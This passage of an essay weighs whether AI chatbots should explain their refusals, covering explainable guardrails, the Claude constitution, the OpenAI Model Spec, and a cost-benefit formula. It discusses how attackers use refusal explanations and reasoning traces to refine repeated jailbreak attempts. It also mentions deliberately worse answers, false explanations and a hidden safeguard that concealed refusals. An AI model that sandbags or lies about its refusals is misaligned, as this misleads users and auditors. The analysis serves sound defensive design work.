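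For chatbots, this supports offering a well-chosen alternative instead of the smallest edit, as Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez's work on loans did. It also supports testing suggestions before offering them. The customer is safe because the insurer has calculated the new price, whereas a chatbot that suggests a new wording is usually guessing. A provider could run each suggestion through the guardrail and the model, and offer it only if it gets a useful answer.

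But the guarantee protects only the person who receives the explanation, because "harm" here means a loss to that person. A recommendation that never leaves its recipient worse off would serve an attacker as reliably as a customer. Vo and colleagues also assume that people either follow the recommendation or stay as they are, which they consider realistic where experimenting is costly, as with insurance. But an attacker on a chatbot will try a dozen variations on the suggestion.

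### Reasons that only reviewers see

A provider can produce a detailed explanation without showing it to the user. Some recent guardrails make this practical.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guardrail that labels a request as safe or unsafe and marks the words responsible for the label. Islam and Surdeanu expect safety reviewers, auditors and subject experts to use the marked words to check whether a block fits the organization's policies and the law.

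To train the guardrail, they needed examples of unsafe requests with the important words marked. They had GPT-4o-mini produce these by asking it two leading questions about each request, one assuming it was safe and the other assuming it was unsafe. They kept the marked words only if the model rejected the false assumption. The largest version of the guardrail has 304 million parameters and got an F1 score of 87.5 out of 100 on one standard test, compared with 86.8 for a guardrail with 8 billion parameters.

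Marking the words that triggered a block is close to giving a counterfactual explanation. If the guardrail marks "solvent", a reviewer can easily see whether the block was a mistake, but an attacker can also see which word to replace. The marked words keep much of their value for correcting errors if only the reviewer sees them and the user sees just the general rule. However, this doesn't help a user who is waiting for an answer unless the reviewer is quick.

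A follow-up guardrail writes out its reasoning only on request. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, started with a larger guardrail that writes the best case for a request being safe, then the best case for it being unsafe, and then compares them. They trained a new guardrail to go through the same stages internally, without writing them out. It is about as accurate as the larger one and decides 19 times as fast when handling one request at a time. If a reviewer asks for the reasoning, a separate component writes it out after the decision.

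This makes it easy to withhold reasons from users, because the system doesn't write any by default. But a reviewer shouldn't treat the reasons it does write as a record of how it reached its decision. The component learned to reproduce what the original guardrail would have written, and Islam and colleagues acknowledge that even reasoning written before a decision may not reflect how the system made it. So an auditor should still change the request and see whether the decision changes.

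The provider also has to decide who counts as a reviewer. Companies that build products on a model legitimately need to know why it refuses their customers, but an attacker can also open a developer account. The most revealing explanations should probably go to people the provider has checked, or to a regulator or court. EU law already allows disclosure to a regulator or court when a company claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret.

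### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, though it doesn't fully fit some specialized models. The blogger Mowshowitz quotes its passage on declining requests in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*. Claude may keep its reasons to itself if it thinks that is prudent, but it must be open about not helping. Anthropic calls this being a "transparent conscientious objector". If Claude does help, it must either do its best or make clear where it is holding back, rather than give a deliberately worse answer and imply that it is the best it can do.

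Under this policy, Claude should at least tell every user honestly that it is refusing, and it decides case by case whether to say more. Mowshowitz says being open about holding back is a good rule for people too. In practice, Anthropic's guardrails go beyond the minimum by giving developers a category and a one-line explanation.

OpenAI revised its rules, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. The revision organizes the rules around five values: honesty, human agency, minimizing harm, care, and faithfulness to what people intend. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty means being truthful about what the model knows and does, human agency means strengthening people's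 ability to understand and to choose, and minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences.

Mowshowitz (2026) remarks in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that these values often conflict. They would conflict when a user asks what would change a refusal, because honesty and agency favor a full answer and harm minimization may not.

Mowshowitz also reports that OpenAI left its most basic commitments, the red lines, unchanged. In the October 2025 version, one of them was that users of the company's own consumer products should be able to see the important rules and reasons behind its models' behavior. OpenAI keeps this promise mainly by publishing the Model Spec. A refused user can look up the general rule there, but can't learn from it why the model applied that rule to their request.

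A refusal such as "I can't help with that" can also leave users unsure whether the model is unable or unwilling to help. Someone who takes it as a lack of ability may give up on a question that a small change would have fixed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that an August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Model Spec.

#### Raw reasoning

Both companies restrict access to reasoning traces. Anthropic blocks requests to repeat them word for word. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI said that users and developers wouldn't see a model's raw reasoning, except possibly in summary. It explained that the reasoning may contain material the model would never put in an answer, such as drafts that break the rules, and that competitors could benefit from it.

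OpenAI's first reason for hiding traces is separate from the case against counterfactuals, because a trace could contain part of the harmful answer, in which case an attacker wouldn't need another attempt. The measured benefit of traces to attackers, by contrast, came from a program that used them to improve its next attempt. Hiding traces can make sense for either reason, but a provider can still give a short explanation that it has written or checked separately.

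### Vague explanations and false ones

A provider that gives false explanations to waste attackers' time would also waste the time of honest users, who have less of it to spare.

The honest user from the earlier example makes two attempts with a 30% chance of success each, and an attacker makes 50 with a 1% chance each. A false suggestion wastes one attempt for each of them. The honest user's chance of leaving without an answer rises from 49% to 70%, while the attacker's chance of success falls only from 39.5% to 38.9%. If there are a thousand honest users for every attacker, the harm to honest users far outweighs the small reduction in attackers' success.

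False explanations also make true ones less useful, because users who have followed a few bad suggestions will stop trusting the rest. An auditor who relies on false explanations could accuse a company of a bias it doesn't have, or miss a real one. A model that lied about its reasons would also break OpenAI's requirement that a model be truthful about what it does.

A provider gains little by lying about its refusals to accounts it already has good reason to think are hostile, because it could instead stop explaining anything to those accounts, or close them. Giving false explanations only to those accounts would spare most honest users, but people wrongly identified as hostile would suffer more from a lie than from silence.

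A model can give a vague explanation if users can tell that it's vague. For example, "This is in an area where I'm cautious, and I won't go into what would change my answer" is true and lets an honest user decide whether to look elsewhere. The model shouldn't give an answer that looks complete but deliberately leaves things out, even though participants in Zheng and colleagues' experiment preferred such answers to other refusals.

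Models can also give false explanations by accident. When a guardrail has blocked a request and the model has no access to the reason, any confident explanation it gives is a guess presented as fact. It would be more honest to say, "A separate filter blocked this, and I can't see why." If the model then suggests a change, it should say that the change is untested.

### When an explanation is worth giving

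The rough sum for withholding can be turned into a rule for each type of explanation. Let p be the share of hostile users among those who would see the explanation, B its benefit to an honest user, H the harm from one successful attack, and Δ the amount by which the explanation raises an attacker's chance of success. Giving the explanation pays when the total benefit is larger than the total harm:

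$$(1 - p)B > p \, \Delta \, H, \quad \text{or} \quad \Delta < \frac{(1 - p)B}{pH}.$$

Suppose one user in a thousand is hostile (p = 0.001) and B is 1, so H is how many times worse a successful attack is than one honest user going without the explanation. The table shows the largest acceptable increase in attack success. The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

| Harm from one success (H) | Largest acceptable increase in attack success |
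|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.9 percentage points |
| 10,000 | 10 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 1 percentage point |
| 1 million | 0.1 percentage points |
| 10 million | 0.01 percentage points |

If H is at the bottom of its range, the provider can explain almost anything, but if H is at the top, even an explanation that helps one attacker in 5,000 would be too dangerous. Reasoning traces helped attackers by 2 to 6 points. If a counterfactual helped them about as much, it would be worth giving when H is below about 17,000 and not when H is above about 50,000. Between those values, the answer would depend on the exact effect.

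The limit on attempts also affects how much a provider can explain. In the earlier example, an explanation that doubled the chance of success per attempt raised the attacker's overall chance by 2.9 percentage points with three attempts and by 24 with fifty. At an H of 10,000, the provider could give that explanation if it allowed three attempts but not if it allowed fifty.

We can use the same rule to compare the replies on the scale. The next table compares each row with a bare refusal, again with p = 0.001. The benefits and risks are guesses for a single subject.

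| Reply | Benefit to an honest user (B) | Added attack success (Δ) | Worth giving when H is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 0.5 | 0.1 points | 500,000 |
| A safe alternative | 0.6 | 0.01 points | 6 million |
| A condition that someone checks | 0.3 | 0.01 points | 3 million |
| Examples far from the boundary | 0.6 | 0.5 points | 120,000 |
| A tested minimal edit | 1.0 | 5 points | 20,000 |

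The last row overstates the case for the minimal edit, because the provider could offer a safe alternative instead. Compared with that alternative, the edit adds only 0.4 to the benefit but 4.99 points to the risk, so it is better only when H is below about 8,000. A minimal edit is harder to justify when the safe alternatives are better.

#### Problems with the calculation

The results depend heavily on p, which is easy to underestimate. One in a thousand of all users might be hostile, but the share must be higher among users a chatbot has refused, and perhaps higher still among those who ask what would have changed the decision. If it is one in a hundred, the acceptable increase at an H of 10,000 falls from 10 points to 1. The hostile share could also rise over time, because attackers may move to whichever chatbot explains the most.

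H can be uncertain by a factor of thousands for a single request. Suppose a request has a 99% chance of having an H of 1,000 and a 1% chance of having an H of 10 million. The average H is about 101,000, which lowers the acceptable increase from nearly 100 points to 1. Almost all of the caution then comes from the 1% possibility, and a small change in that probability estimate would change the decision.

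Δ depends on H because providers protect the most dangerous subjects with the strongest guardrails, and an explanation saves an attacker the most attempts against those guardrails.

The sum also counts one small loss to each of a thousand people the same as a thousand small losses to one person. Some people get refusals more often than others, and a provider could use the average to justify leaving the same biology students or security staff without explanations every day. If a refusal affects someone's job or legal position, they may be owed a reason even when the sum weighs against giving one.

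If H were large enough, the rule would forbid admitting that a refusal had happened, since an attacker learns something even from a bare refusal. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 followed that logic, and the company dropped it within days. A provider that wants to prevent such deception has to require honesty whatever the value of H, and use the calculation only to choose among honest replies.
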